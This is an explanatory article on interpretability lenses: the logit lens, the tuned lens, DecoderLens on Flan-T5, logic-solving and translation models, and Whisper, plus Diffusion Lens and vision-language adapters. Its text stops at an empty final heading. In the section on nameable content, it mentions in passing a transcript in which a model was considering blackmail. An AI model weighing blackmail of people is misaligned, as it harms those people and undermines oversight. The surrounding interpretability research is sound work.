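# Lens methods for encoder-decoder, vision-language and text-to-image models

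## The logit lens and the six assumptions it makes

A lens is a procedure that turns a neural network's intermediate state into something a person can read, usually by using the model's own later parts. The state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The best-known lens, the logit lens, works on language models. It takes the state of a middle layer and returns the words the model would predict if all the later layers did nothing. Researchers use it to find how deep in a network a guess or a fact first appears.

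The logit lens needs the part at the end of a language model that converts a vector into scores for words. Many models lack that part, or have it far from the states researchers want to read. A translation model has a separate encoder for the source sentence, and that encoder never outputs words. An image generator has a text encoder whose output is used to make a picture. A chatbot that accepts photographs turns patches of each image into vectors, which are placed among the vectors for the prompt's words but do not come from words. Researchers have built lenses for all of these models, and each lens keeps some of the logit lens's assumptions and drops others. The assumptions are easiest to see in the model for which the logit lens was invented.

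### From hidden state to word

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides the computation into three stages: an embedding gives each token its first vector, a stack of layers changes the vectors, and an unembedding turns them into scores.

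Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, in a language model only from earlier positions to later ones. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on every position alone. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, so that for any one position

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l, a_l is what attention adds and f_l is what the MLP adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes into it stays there until another layer actively removes it.

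After the last layer, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to produce one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Training teaches the model to predict the next token at every position.

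In 2020 a writer who goes by nostalgebraist tried applying those last two steps too early. The post, *interpreting GPT*, took hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and computed

logits = W_U · norm(h_l)

for each of them. That is the whole method. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a useful way to see what it leaves out. The model's real output is W_U · norm(h_l + everything that the later layers add), and the logit lens sets "everything that the later layers add" to zero.

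The results made a surprising amount of sense. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, but later ones gave words of the right part of speech and then predictions close to the final output. On the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, after the words "model with 175", a middle layer's top prediction was "million", the final output was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". After "an aut", a middle layer predicted the ending of "autoreceptor" before later layers converged on "autoregressive".

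One of nostalgebraist's tests also exposed a gap in what the lens shows. The text used "plasma" in two parallel sentences, so the model could predict the second occurrence by copying the first. GPT-2 did predict it, but "plasma" reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the word through the earlier layers in some form, but the lens did not show it there. In the post, nostalgebraist warns that token scores show only some of what the activations hold.

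### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers, and omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic short. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "the". The final state is (2, 1). Each logit is the dot product of the state with one row, which gives 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −2 for "the". After the softmax, "cat" has a probability of about 72%.

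Suppose that an earlier layer holds the same content rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2), and that a later layer rotates it back. No information is missing, but the lens multiplies (−1, 2) by the same three rows and gets −1, 2 and 1, so the readout is "dog", at about 71%. This is wrong, but the probability is so close to the correct word's 72% that the error can't be detected from the readout alone.

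Nostalgebraist raised this possibility in the original post: a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the trick would fail on it. Two features of ordinary training work against that. Since each layer adds to its input, leaving the input where it is takes no effort, while rotating it takes a large and specific update. And weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies and no guarantee. (A rotation of the *whole* model would do no harm. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate the residual stream together with every matrix that touches it and the model behaves as before. The trouble starts when one layer's directions differ from another's.)

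### What has to hold for the readout to mean something

The short formula relies on six unstated assumptions. It helps to separate them because encoders, image tokens and image generators break different ones.

1. **Continuous path.** Residual connections run from the layer under study to the output head. What the state holds at layer 20 is then a part of the very sum that the head receives at the end, unless some layer in between removes it. The lens reads an unfinished sum, but a sum of the right kind.

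2. **Shared coordinates.** Layers encode content in nearly the same directions. The rotated example breaks this assumption and no other. Recent reviews of the method treat it as the weak spot: *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the mismatch in format between middle and final layers as the critical limitation of the plain logit lens. How much it matters depends on depth. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran the lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question that needs "Mars" as an unspoken step towards the answer "red". In the upper layers the lens returned both words. Below about 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

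3. **One position.** The head reads each position separately. Attention may have brought in context from elsewhere in the text, but the normalisation and W_U work on a single vector with no access to its neighbours. That is why a readout has an address, this token at this layer. It also means that the lens misses anything that several positions hold only jointly.

4. **Trained position.** Training made that position predict a token. In GPT-2 this is true everywhere, since every position has a next token to get right. Where training sets no such target, nothing pushes the final state towards any row of W_U, and a sensible word in the readout is a by-product that needs explaining. Even where the assumption holds, the prediction concerns the *next* token. A good readout at the word "Barack" is "Obama".

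5. **Nameable content.** Vocabulary tokens can express what the state holds. Longer words already strain this. Gurnee and colleagues built a newer vocabulary-based lens, J-Lens, which puts an averaged linear map in place of the skipped layers. In a transcript where the model was considering blackmail, it could return only "black", because "blackmail" is more than one token; "photosynthesis" came out as "phot". The logit lens scores the same vocabulary and has the same limit. There may also be a great deal in a state that no word names. In the same work, the part of a state that a small set of word directions could account for never exceeded 10% of its variance.

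6. **Passive head.** The head adds nothing of its own. A rescaling and one matrix multiplication cannot supply a missing fact, so if "Paris" comes out, something in the vector pointed towards "Paris". This is the assumption that makes the logit lens attractive as evidence, though even here it holds only roughly. The softmax produces a ranking from any vector, noise included, and some tokens do better than they should. Belrose and colleagues compared the average readout of each layer in the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B with the model's average output, and found a gap of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Between the outputs of a small and a large model of one family, Pythia, the same measure gave 0.0068 bits.

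Even if a lens satisfies all six assumptions, the model may not use the information that the lens decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a token decoded by the logit lens is at most information recoverable from the state. To show that the computation depends on this information, researchers must intervene, for example with an ablation, where they remove or replace part of the state and check whether the output changes.

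### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable before layer 21, even with a variant that kept the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word was often the input token. They traced the failures to two causes, and their tuned lens includes a fix for each.

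The first cause is that the later layers' updates do not average to zero. Suppose that in the toy model the state at some layer is (1, 1) and the remaining layers add (1, 0) whatever the text says. The logit lens gives "cat" and "dog" about 47% each. Adding the constant (1, 0) before reading the state restores (2, 1) and the answer "cat". The second cause is that the coordinates drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, the covariance of the hidden states differs steadily more between layers that are further apart, and across models it often changes sharply at the final layer. Correcting this drift takes a matrix instead of a constant. For the rotated state (−1, 2), that matrix is the one that undoes the rotation.

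Put together, the tuned lens applies a learned affine map, a matrix A_l and a constant b_l, before the usual readout:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own map. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the map's matrix as the identity plus a learned correction. When the correction and the constant are both zero, the result is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues start every map at the identity, freeze the model, and train each map for 250 steps to bring the readout at layer l as close as possible to the model's final distribution.

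The training target matters for the passive head assumption. A probe trained on human labels can learn to solve the labelling task itself, whereas Belrose and colleagues argue that training a map to match the model's output does not reward learning anything beyond what the model has learned.

Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was much less biased towards particular tokens. There is also decent evidence that drift was the problem. A map fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with a small loss, and in Pythia 12B this loss tended to be larger when the covariances of the two layers were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss).

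It has since become less clear what the tuned lens is useful for. Gurnee and colleagues confirm that it predicts the model's output better than the other lenses they tried, at every depth. On the Mars question, however, it returned "red" from 38% of the depth onward and pushed "Mars" down the ranking. Because it shows the answer early, the plain logit lens is better for researchers who want to see the steps in between. In roughly the first third of the network, the learned matrix was effectively the identity, and when they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readout. The gain at those layers therefore came entirely from the constant, which is the same for every input.

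For this reason, *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tuned lens out of its comparison of readout methods. It includes the logit lens, J-Lens and Patchscopes, which transplants a state into another prompt and lets the model continue from there.

The tuned lens has a further problem in models other than plain language models. It addresses the shared-coordinates assumption by relying more heavily on the trained-position assumption, because it is trained to match the model's prediction *at that position*. If the model was never trained to predict anything there, the lens learns to match an arbitrary output, and if the position belongs to an encoder without a vocabulary, there is no output to match.

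### Three architectures that break the assumptions

The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), was an encoder-decoder model built for translation. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder generates the translation token by token. In any attention layer, each position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of other positions. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value vector the querying position receives. In the cross-attention layers, which connect the decoder to the encoder, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output, so every decoder position can draw on the whole input.

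The logit lens applies unchanged to the decoder, which has its own residual stream ending in a normalisation and an unembedding matrix. It does not apply to the encoder because, as *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) explains, no residual stream runs between the two. The encoder's vectors reach the decoder only after cross-attention has transformed them and mixed them across positions, which violates the assumptions of a continuous path and a one-position reading. Encoder positions were also never trained to predict a next token. The assumption of shared coordinates fails too in one small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained, where encoder states have 128 numbers and decoder states have 64, so the decoder's unembedding matrix does not fit the encoder states. *DecoderLens* instead uses the entire decoder as the head. This keeps the readout in words, but the head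 is far from passive because the decoder is itself a trained language generator.

Adapter-style vision-language models are a less clear-cut case. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the design using LLaVA 1.5, a widely studied open model. An image encoder divides the picture into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. A small trained network, the adapter, maps each patch vector into the input space of a language model, where the 576 resulting image tokens come before the text of the prompt. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a single linear layer as the adapter can be enough, with the image encoder and the language model both frozen.

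At the text positions of such a model, the logit lens works as before. It cannot work in the image encoder, which has no vocabulary and is separated from the language model by the adapter. The formula does run unmodified on the image tokens, because they pass through the same layers as words, their vectors have the right length, and a residual path leads from each of them to the output head. But its output there may not mean anything. In the standard training set-up that Krojer and colleagues describe, the loss covers only the caption tokens, so image positions are never trained to predict a word. Neo and colleagues add that the adapter's output has no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary at the point where it enters the language model. For image tokens, the assumptions of continuous path, one position and passive head still hold, while trained position fails. Shared coordinates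 and nameable content have to be tested by experiment, for example by checking whether the language model's layers move the vector for a patch of fur towards the direction for "dog" without being directly trained to do so.

The logit lens cannot be applied to text-to-image models. These models join a text encoder to a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, which generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad et al., 2024) studies Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a version of CLIP's, and DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5 as its encoder. In both, the encoder's final states pass through a normalisation, and the diffusion model then uses them through cross-attention while it denoises. Neither pipeline contains the unembedding matrix that the logit lens needs, and CLIP's text encoder was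 never trained with a language-modelling objective.

Toker and colleagues replace W_U with the diffusion model, so the readout is an image. They keep the final normalisation, without which the images lose coherence. This considerably relaxes the nameable-content assumption, because an image can show the shape of an animal for which the vocabulary has no single token. However, the passive-head assumption holds less well, since a diffusion model has learned what plausible images look like and can add detail that the encoder's state did not specify.

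## DecoderLens on factual questions and logic formulas

Langedijk and colleagues examine what an earlier encoder layer holds by stopping the encoder there, passing that layer's output to the decoder, and reading the text the decoder generates. This method, DecoderLens, needs no training or new parts, but because the decoder is a complete text generator, it is often hard to tell whether the encoder or the decoder supplied an answer.

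### Stopping the encoder early

For the question "What is the capital of Colombia?", the procedure runs as follows.

1. The encoder splits the question into tokens and processes them up to layer i, which gives one vector per token.
2. Each vector goes through f, the operation that normally follows the encoder's last layer. This is usually a normalisation.
3. The decoder, with all its weights unchanged, cross-attends to these vectors instead of the ones from the last layer.
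4. The decoder generates text one token at a time, with the same vectors available at every step.

In symbols, w is the input, n is the number of encoder layers, and Enc(w)_i stands for the vectors of all the input tokens after layer i:

ordinary output = Dec(f(Enc(w)_n))

DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc(w)_i))

At i = n, the readout is the model's ordinary answer. At i = 0, the decoder receives the token embeddings before any encoder layer has processed them.

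Engineers make the same cut to save time. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes a system called MuE that stops the encoder once its states barely change from one layer to the next, and passes them straight to the decoder. (Langedijk and colleagues also applied DecoderLens to speech recognition, and *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) uses it again on speech encoders.)

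Why go through the whole decoder, when the unembedding matrix sits right there at the end of it? No residual path leads there from the encoder: the decoder's residual stream starts from the embedding of the last word generated, and the encoder contributes to it only through cross-attention. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) splits the result of a cross-attention block into a residual part, which comes from the decoder's own states, and a part that comes from the encoder. For one attention head, the encoder's part has the form

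Σ_j α_j W e_j

where e_j is the encoder's vector for input token j, W is a learned matrix, and the weights α_j add up to 1. This part is one of the updates that the decoder's layers add, so setting those updates to zero, as the logit lens does, would remove the encoder's contribution altogether.

Even if an encoder's vectors matched the output embedding matrix in size, they would not be suited to scoring words. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) presents a recent encoder-decoder model that uses a single embedding matrix for the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the decoder's output. Multiplying an encoder vector by that matrix would give a score for every word, but training shaped the encoder's final vectors for cross-attention, not for scoring words.

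DecoderLens relies on the encoder's residual stream. It assumes that the state at layer i is an unfinished version of the state at layer n, in roughly the same coordinates. If it isn't, the mismatch affects both the attention weights α_j and the content W e_j, because the decoder computes them with matrices that it learned only on last-layer vectors.

DecoderLens drops the assumption that each readout comes from one position. Its readout belongs to a layer and the whole input, so it doesn't show which token's vector mattered. However, the readout can be a name of several tokens or a full sentence, which a single row of scores cannot express. Langedijk and colleagues also suggest that a full decoder may handle unfamiliar states better than a single projection to the vocabulary would. That is plausible, but this ability also causes most of the method's problems, because the decoder handles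 such states by producing plausible-sounding text.

### Capitals in Flan-T5

Flan-T5 is a family of encoder-decoder language models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Langedijk and colleagues asked three of them, with 0.78, 3.0 and 11.3 billion parameters, for the capitals of all 193 member states of the United Nations. Each model has 24 encoder layers. (The paper's limitations section puts all its models under 700 million parameters, which cannot be right for this experiment. It also gives all three Flan-T5 models hidden states of 1,024 numbers, whereas a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 2,048 for the 3-billion model.)

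They asked every question twice, once with standard capitalization and once in lowercase, and sorted the readouts into seven types: the correct capital, another city, the country, a repetition of the question, a tautology ("The capital of X is the capital of X"), an empty answer, and everything else. An answer counted as correct if the full string matched.

In all three models, the top layer gave the most accurate readouts for lowercase questions, but an intermediate layer did better for capitalised questions.

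In the 3-billion-parameter model, the readouts for Colombia show how unevenly the answer develops across layers. Layer 0 yields "What", and layers 3 and 8 repeat the question. Layer 12 yields "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá." Layer 16 yields "Colombians are a very friendly people", layer 19 "Buenos Aires", layer 21 "colombia", and layer 24, the top layer, "bogota".

The pattern also varied with model size. The smallest model repeated the question over a long run of layers. The middle one repeated it in its lower layers, where it also produced bare country names. The largest did less of this and, for capitalised questions, reached correct answers at much lower layers.

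Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two spellings comes from the tokeniser, which splits 188 of the 193 lowercase country names into several tokens but only 87 of the capitalised ones. A model has to combine the pieces of a name before it can look up anything about the country, and that takes extra layers. They offer this as speculation, and no experiment in the paper tests it. If the explanation is right, the correct answer should appear at an earlier layer for the 106 capitalised names that stay whole than for the 87 that are split. The explanation would account for why lowercase questions need more layers, but not for why answers to capitalised questions get worse after the best layer.

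Two features of the evaluation could account for some of that decline. The researchers picked the best of 24 layers on the same questions they used to score it, which slightly inflates its score. The scoring also depends on spelling. The top layer produces "bogota" instead of "Bogotá", so if the match was sensitive to capitals or accents, part of that layer's deficit would come from spelling. Neither seems likely to explain the whole pattern, which appeared in three models and vanished in all three when the questions were in lowercase.

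### Which half of the model knows the capital

From these results, Langedijk and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in intermediate layers than at the top, and that it stores the information in different places depending on capitalisation. The experiment supports a weaker but still surprising claim, that Flan-T5 answers more of the capitalised questions correctly without its last few encoder layers. It doesn't show where the model stores the information, because the decoder is also a language model and may well have learned the capital cities itself.

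The readout would be the same if layer 12 held no trace of Bogotá, only the words "capital" and "Colombia" in a form that the decoder could use to work out the answer. The early successes of the largest model could therefore reflect a decoder that needs less information from the encoder to answer correctly.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that this worry holds in practice. They studied methods for decoder-only models in which one language model (the verbalizer) answers questions about the hidden states of another (the target). One of their tasks, naming a given country's currency, is close to the capitals test. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, a verbalizer fine-tuned to read hidden states got 79% right. The same model got 82% when it received only the question as text, without hidden states.

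They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's states at layer 15, and answered the currency questions from the reconstructed text. Accuracy was 79% to 82%, depending on which version of Llama answered. So a model that reads the states can supply the answer from its own knowledge, even if the states carry only the input.

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues ran another experiment in which they invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and taught these facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful reading of the target's states should have scored about zero, since the target had never seen these people. But the fine-tuned verbalizer named the right favourite food 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten options, so luck explains some of this, but hardly all of it.

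DecoderLens has one advantage over a verbalizer because its decoder is part of the model under study. If the decoder supplies "Bogotá" as the capital of Colombia, the model as a whole does contain that fact. But this doesn't show whether the *encoder layer* contains it, which is what people use DecoderLens to find out. To help settle this, one could edit the decoder's weights until it associates Colombia with another city, then feed it the layer-12 states from the unedited encoder. If the readout changes to the new city, the decoder was supplying the answer.

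Repetitions of the question are better evidence than correct answers that the readout draws on the encoder's states. When the readout at layer 3 repeats the question with the right country, the country's name must have come from those states, because the decoder alone could not produce "Colombia" for the Colombia question and "Kenya" for the Kenya question.

### A model with no outside knowledge

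The second experiment avoids the problem of background knowledge by using a small encoder-decoder model that Langedijk and colleagues trained from scratch on propositional logic. The input is a formula built from at most five variables, a to e, and the operators "not", "and", "or", "if and only if" and "exclusive or" (XOR, true when exactly one of its two parts is true). The output is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. For "not a, and b or c", a correct output is "a 0 b 1", where 0 means false and 1 means true. The model can leave c out because its value makes no difference once b is true.

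A variable has no meaning outside its formula, so there are no facts for the decoder to memorise. The encoder and decoder have six layers each. The training set paired each of 800,000 random formulas of up to 35 symbols with one correct assignment from a conventional solver, even when many were possible. The model reached 93% accuracy on new formulas. The results below combine three models trained from different random starting points.

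Each of the five variables can be true, false or absent, so there are 3^5 = 243 possible outputs, or 242 without the empty one. On average, 29% of these satisfy a given formula, which is the chance level for the task.

The readouts for the formula "not d XOR not a" change from layer to layer. The formula is true exactly when a and d have different values.

| Encoder layer | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|
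| 0 (embeddings) | a 1, b 1, c 1, e 1 | d is missing; b, c and e are not in the formula |
| 1 | a 1, b 1, d 1, e 1 | a and d are equal, so the formula is false |
| 2 | a 0, d 0, e 0 | a and d are equal |
| 3 | a 0, b 0, d 0 | a and d are equal |
| 4 | a 0, d 1 | correct |
| 5 | a 0, d 1 | correct |
| 6 | a 0, d 1 | correct |

On 200,000 validation formulas, DecoderLens outputs from the embedding layer and the first two layers scored below the chance accuracy of 29% and often contained variables that were not in the formula. At layers 3 and 4, these variables largely disappeared and accuracy rose well above chance.

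In about 20% of cases, layer 5 or 6 shortens the previous layer's output by removing variables, 1.3 on average. For "not b, and c or a", layers 2 to 4 give "a 1 b 0 c 1", which is correct but longer than necessary. Layer 5 drops c, leaving "a 1 b 0". Layer 6 restores c and drops a, giving "b 0 c 1". Both short answers are correct, but layer 6 replaces a variable instead of removing one, so "refinement" describes this example less well than it describes the average.

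In 2.6% of cases, layer 5 gave a correct assignment but layer 6, the last layer, did not. Langedijk and colleagues liken this to the "overthinking" that other researchers have found in language models. Only a fifth of these failures came from removing a variable that the answer needed. The full model fails on about 7% of formulas. If both figures describe similar formulas, the model had a correct answer one layer earlier in more than a third of its errors.

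### Local solutions at layer 3

In the table, layer 3 mistakenly sets both a and d to false. Both variables appear with "not" in front of them, so making each one false would make sense if one looked at them separately and ignored the XOR between them. Langedijk and colleagues call this a local solution, which assigns 0 to every negated variable and 1 to every variable that appears plain.

The DecoderLens paper built 30,000 logic formulas from four templates and kept only those that the full model solves. The first template joins four variables, each plain or negated, with "and". The second joins two XORs that share no variables, and the third joins two XORs that share one. The fourth chains three "or" clauses so that every variable appears once plain and once negated, which leaves no local solution.

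Layer 3 already solves the first template but fails on the XORs. This is because a local solution makes every plain or negated variable in the formula true. An "and" requires this, but an XOR of two true parts is false, so the local solution to an XOR of two variables is always wrong.

At layer 3, a local solution appeared for at least one of the two subformulas in 87% of cases and for both in 53%. If the model picked the values of four distinct variables by coin flip, each pair would match its local solution a quarter of the time, so at least one pair would match in 44% of cases and both in 6%. Other layers produced local solutions much less often than layer 3. Performance improved most at layer 4 on everything except simple conjunctions, although formulas with one XOR nested in another still did worse than the rest.

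Langedijk and colleagues interpret this to mean that each variable collects information about its own likely value in earlier layers, and the variables exchange information only in later ones. The architecture doesn't require that order. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) points out, in an informal argument for using encoders on logic problems, that each encoder layer lets every token draw on the entire input. The vectors for a and d could therefore take account of each other, and of the XOR between them, at layer 1. If this doesn't happen until layer 4, the model learned that order during training.

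Another possible explanation is that the local solution comes partly from the decoder. Layer 3 may already represent the XOR in a form that the decoder cannot yet use, while the "not" signs are readable. A decoder that can use only the signs would produce exactly these outputs, so DecoderLens can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also doesn't show which attention heads or MLP units perform the computation within a layer, as Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge.

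### Random noise and unreadable layers

Nearly all the wrong answers in the logic experiment were well formed, listing variables in alphabetical order, each followed by a 0 or a 1. This format comes from the decoder. Langedijk and colleagues report in a footnote that when they fed the decoder random noise, it still produced variables with truth values in the correct order. A well-formed readout is therefore no evidence that the encoder layer holds any information.

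The same must apply to fluent sentences from Flan-T5. In "Colombians are a very friendly people", the reference to Colombia is evidence about layer 16 because it depends on the input, but the good English is not.

The decoder's accuracy on noise would also be a better baseline than the theoretical 29%, which treats all 242 outputs as equally likely. Long assignments are right more often than short ones, because a short assignment must make the formula true whatever values the other variables take. A decoder that tends to produce long assignments could therefore beat 29% without using its input. This probably matters little in the logic model, since its early layers named extra variables and still scored below 29%. For a new model, it would be sensible to measure how often the decoder is right when given noise or the encoder states of a different input, and to count only accuracy above that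 rate.

Failed readouts are just as easy to misread. An empty or nonsensical readout may mean only that the decoder can't use the information a layer contains. At layer 0, for example, the encoder has only looked up a vector for each symbol. Every later layer works from those vectors alone, and the full model solves 93% of formulas, so the vectors must contain the information needed to solve them. Yet the readout at layer 0 is worse than chance and names variables that do not occur in the formula.

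Langedijk and colleagues attribute the empty and hallucinated readouts from early layers to representational drift, meaning that earlier encoder layers may represent a feature differently from the last layer, the only one whose output the decoder was trained to use. The tuned lens corrects the equivalent problem in language models.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives figures on how much information drift can hide in Mistral 7B, a decoder-only model. At block 15, with 53% of the computation still to do, the model's own output head picked the same token as the full model only 5.5% of the time. A copy of the head, trained for 500 steps on states from that block, agreed 30.2% of the time. The copy no doubt learned some new things in training, but a linear head on top of a normalisation can't do much reasoning, so most of the improvement must reflect information that was already present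 but that the original head couldn't decode. At block 27 the gap was smaller, with 33.7% agreement for the original head and 49.4% for the trained copy.

The last layer of an encoder may be a special case. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined the 12-layer encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model, using 101 core concepts in 135 languages. Representations of the same concept in different languages were most similar at layer 10. At layer 11, the last, different concepts moved further apart and grammatical detail about verbs and pronouns became more prominent. The paper interprets this change as preparation for decoding. If so, even the second-to-last layer's output is in a somewhat different format from the one the decoder normally receives.

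Drift can make a layer seem to hold less information than it does, but it is hard to see how it would make a layer look better than the top one. Drift therefore does not undermine the Flan-T5 finding on capitalised questions, although it remains unclear whether the encoder or the decoder supplied the capitals. The layer at which a correct logic formula first appears is weaker evidence, because the encoder may have worked out the solution before the decoder could read it.

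The obvious remedy is to learn a map for each layer, as the tuned lens does. Langedijk and colleagues mention this option but leave it out to keep the method free of training. In an encoder, the natural target for such a map is each token's last-layer state, so the position doesn't need to predict a word. The map would have to stay simple, or it would start to do the computation of the layers it replaces. Some researchers have built models whose decoders cross-attend to all the encoder layers from the start of training, to improve performance. The decoder in such a model would already have learned to read the middle layers, so an empty readout would be much better evidence that a layer is empty.

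## DecoderLens on translation and speech recognition

Translation and speech recognition suit DecoderLens better than questions about capital cities, because the decoder can't have learned in training which sentence someone would type or speak, whereas it may have learned the capital of Colombia. An unusual name that appears correctly in the readout therefore almost certainly came from the encoder's states. Empty and wrong readouts are as hard to interpret as in the logic experiment.

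### A translation taking shape

Langedijk and colleagues tested NLLB-600M, a small NLLB translation model with 12 encoder layers. They used it to translate 1,012 sentences from the Flores-101 dataset between English and five other languages, in both directions. They chose Italian, French and Dutch as languages with plenty of training data, and Xhosa and Zulu as languages with little.

The DecoderLens paper measures translation quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and with COMET, a trained network that estimates quality. It measures repetition by comparing how often the most common token occurs in the output and in the human translation. For reordering, it counts the edits that turn the source sentence's syntax tree into the output's tree, then subtracts the same count for the human translation. A negative result means the output stays closer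 to the source's structure than the human translation does.

In one of the English sentences, Siminoff appears on the shopping television channel QVC in late 2017. The French readouts are translated back into English below.

| Encoder layer | Readout |
|---|---|
| 1 | On television, it is possible to take a break in the conversation. |
| 3 | In 2017, the television set was challenged to television. |
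| 4 | In 2017, the television channel of television was put up for sale. |
| 5 and 6 | In 2017, Siminoff appeared on the television channel QVC. |
| 7 | The same, with "shopping" added |
| 11 and 12 | The same, with "late" added |

The layer 1 output is good French but has little to do with the source beyond the word "television". Langedijk and colleagues think the layer 4 output reflects a misreading of "shopping channel" as a channel for sale.

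Another example, a French sentence about more than 4,000,000 people who went to Rome for a funeral, shows similar steps. The English readout has 4 people at layer 1, 4,000 at layers 2 to 5, and the full number from layer 6. The French word for "funeral", "enterrement", comes out as "entertainment" at layers 4 and 5 and as "funeral" from layer 6. Spelling seems to count for more than meaning in the early layers, though the decoder may have introduced the "entertainment" mistake by itself.

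Across all language pairs, the readouts from the first half of the encoder are highly repetitive. Repetition drops to the level of the human translations around the middle layers, where quality also rises fastest (except in translations into Xhosa and Zulu). The outputs also reorder the source less than human translators do, which Langedijk and colleagues take as further evidence that middle layers work locally. This evidence is weak because they also report that word order settles early, so the model as a whole may simply stay close to the source order.

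### Poor readouts in Xhosa and Zulu

Translations *into* Xhosa and Zulu lack the sharp improvement halfway through the encoder. NLLB's encoder receives a tag for the source language, while the tag for the target language goes to the decoder. The layer-6 states of an English sentence are therefore identical whether the decoder writes French or Zulu, so a good French readout and a poor Zulu one would come from the same states. This means the encoder can't finish processing a sentence later just because the target is Xhosa or Zulu.

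Translations in the other direction point the same way. From Xhosa and Zulu into English, quality does rise sharply halfway through.

Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the decoder behaves erratically on states unlike those it was trained on. They connect this with earlier evidence that translation models rely less on the source sentence when translating into low-resource languages. Such a decoder relies more on the words it has already produced, so an early error can lead to more. Translation into Zulu may also need some detail that the encoder adds only in its last layers and that translation into French doesn't need. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and BLEU may exaggerate the gap, since Xhosa and Zulu pack much of a sentence into long words and BLEU counts a whole word as wrong if its ending is wrong.

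### Whisper

Whisper is OpenAI's open speech recogniser. Its encoder processes a spectrogram of the recording, and its decoder writes either a transcript or an English translation. Langedijk and colleagues tested the base, small and medium versions, which have 6, 12 and 24 encoder layers. They used 100 sentences in each of nine languages from CoVoST 2, a speech translation dataset. The languages were English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch, Japanese, Arabic, Persian and Turkish. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text.

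The error rate generally fell with depth, and it fell earlier for transcription than for translation. Here too, the decoder receives the instruction to transcribe or translate, so both tasks use the same encoder states. The states of a middle layer are often good enough for transcribing the speech but not yet for translating it.

In one English recording, the speaker says that "turning off gadgets that are not in use" saves a lot of energy. The medium model's readouts were as follows:

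- Layers 1 to 7 give nothing.
- Layers 8 to 14 give "of the world", "tornado", some long sentences about other things, and "tony i am glad you are here".
- Layer 15 gives the whole sentence except that "in use" has become "news".
- Layer 20 has "not used", and layer 21 corrects it to "not in use".

Most utterances in all nine languages followed this pattern. But the readouts before layer 15 are still partly related to the recording. "Tornado" and "tony" start with the same consonant as "turning", and layer 13 twice produces "turn it over to you". Some of the sound seems to reach the decoder, which builds a sentence around it.

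An earlier layer can even give a better transcript than the last one. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* tested layers 24 to 32 of Whisper-large-v2 on seven low-resource languages. It chose the best layer on one set of recordings and tested it on another, which avoids the selection problem in the Flan-T5 experiment. For Javanese, stopping at layer 29 cut the character error rate from 41.3% to 36.1%, and the transcript contained fewer Indonesian words. Five of the seven languages improved on both character and word errors. Kyrgyz improved the most, from 138%, but its character error rate was still 100.5%. A rate above 100% requires extra text in the transcript, so the improvement probably came mainly from the model making up less.

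### Empty and invented transcripts

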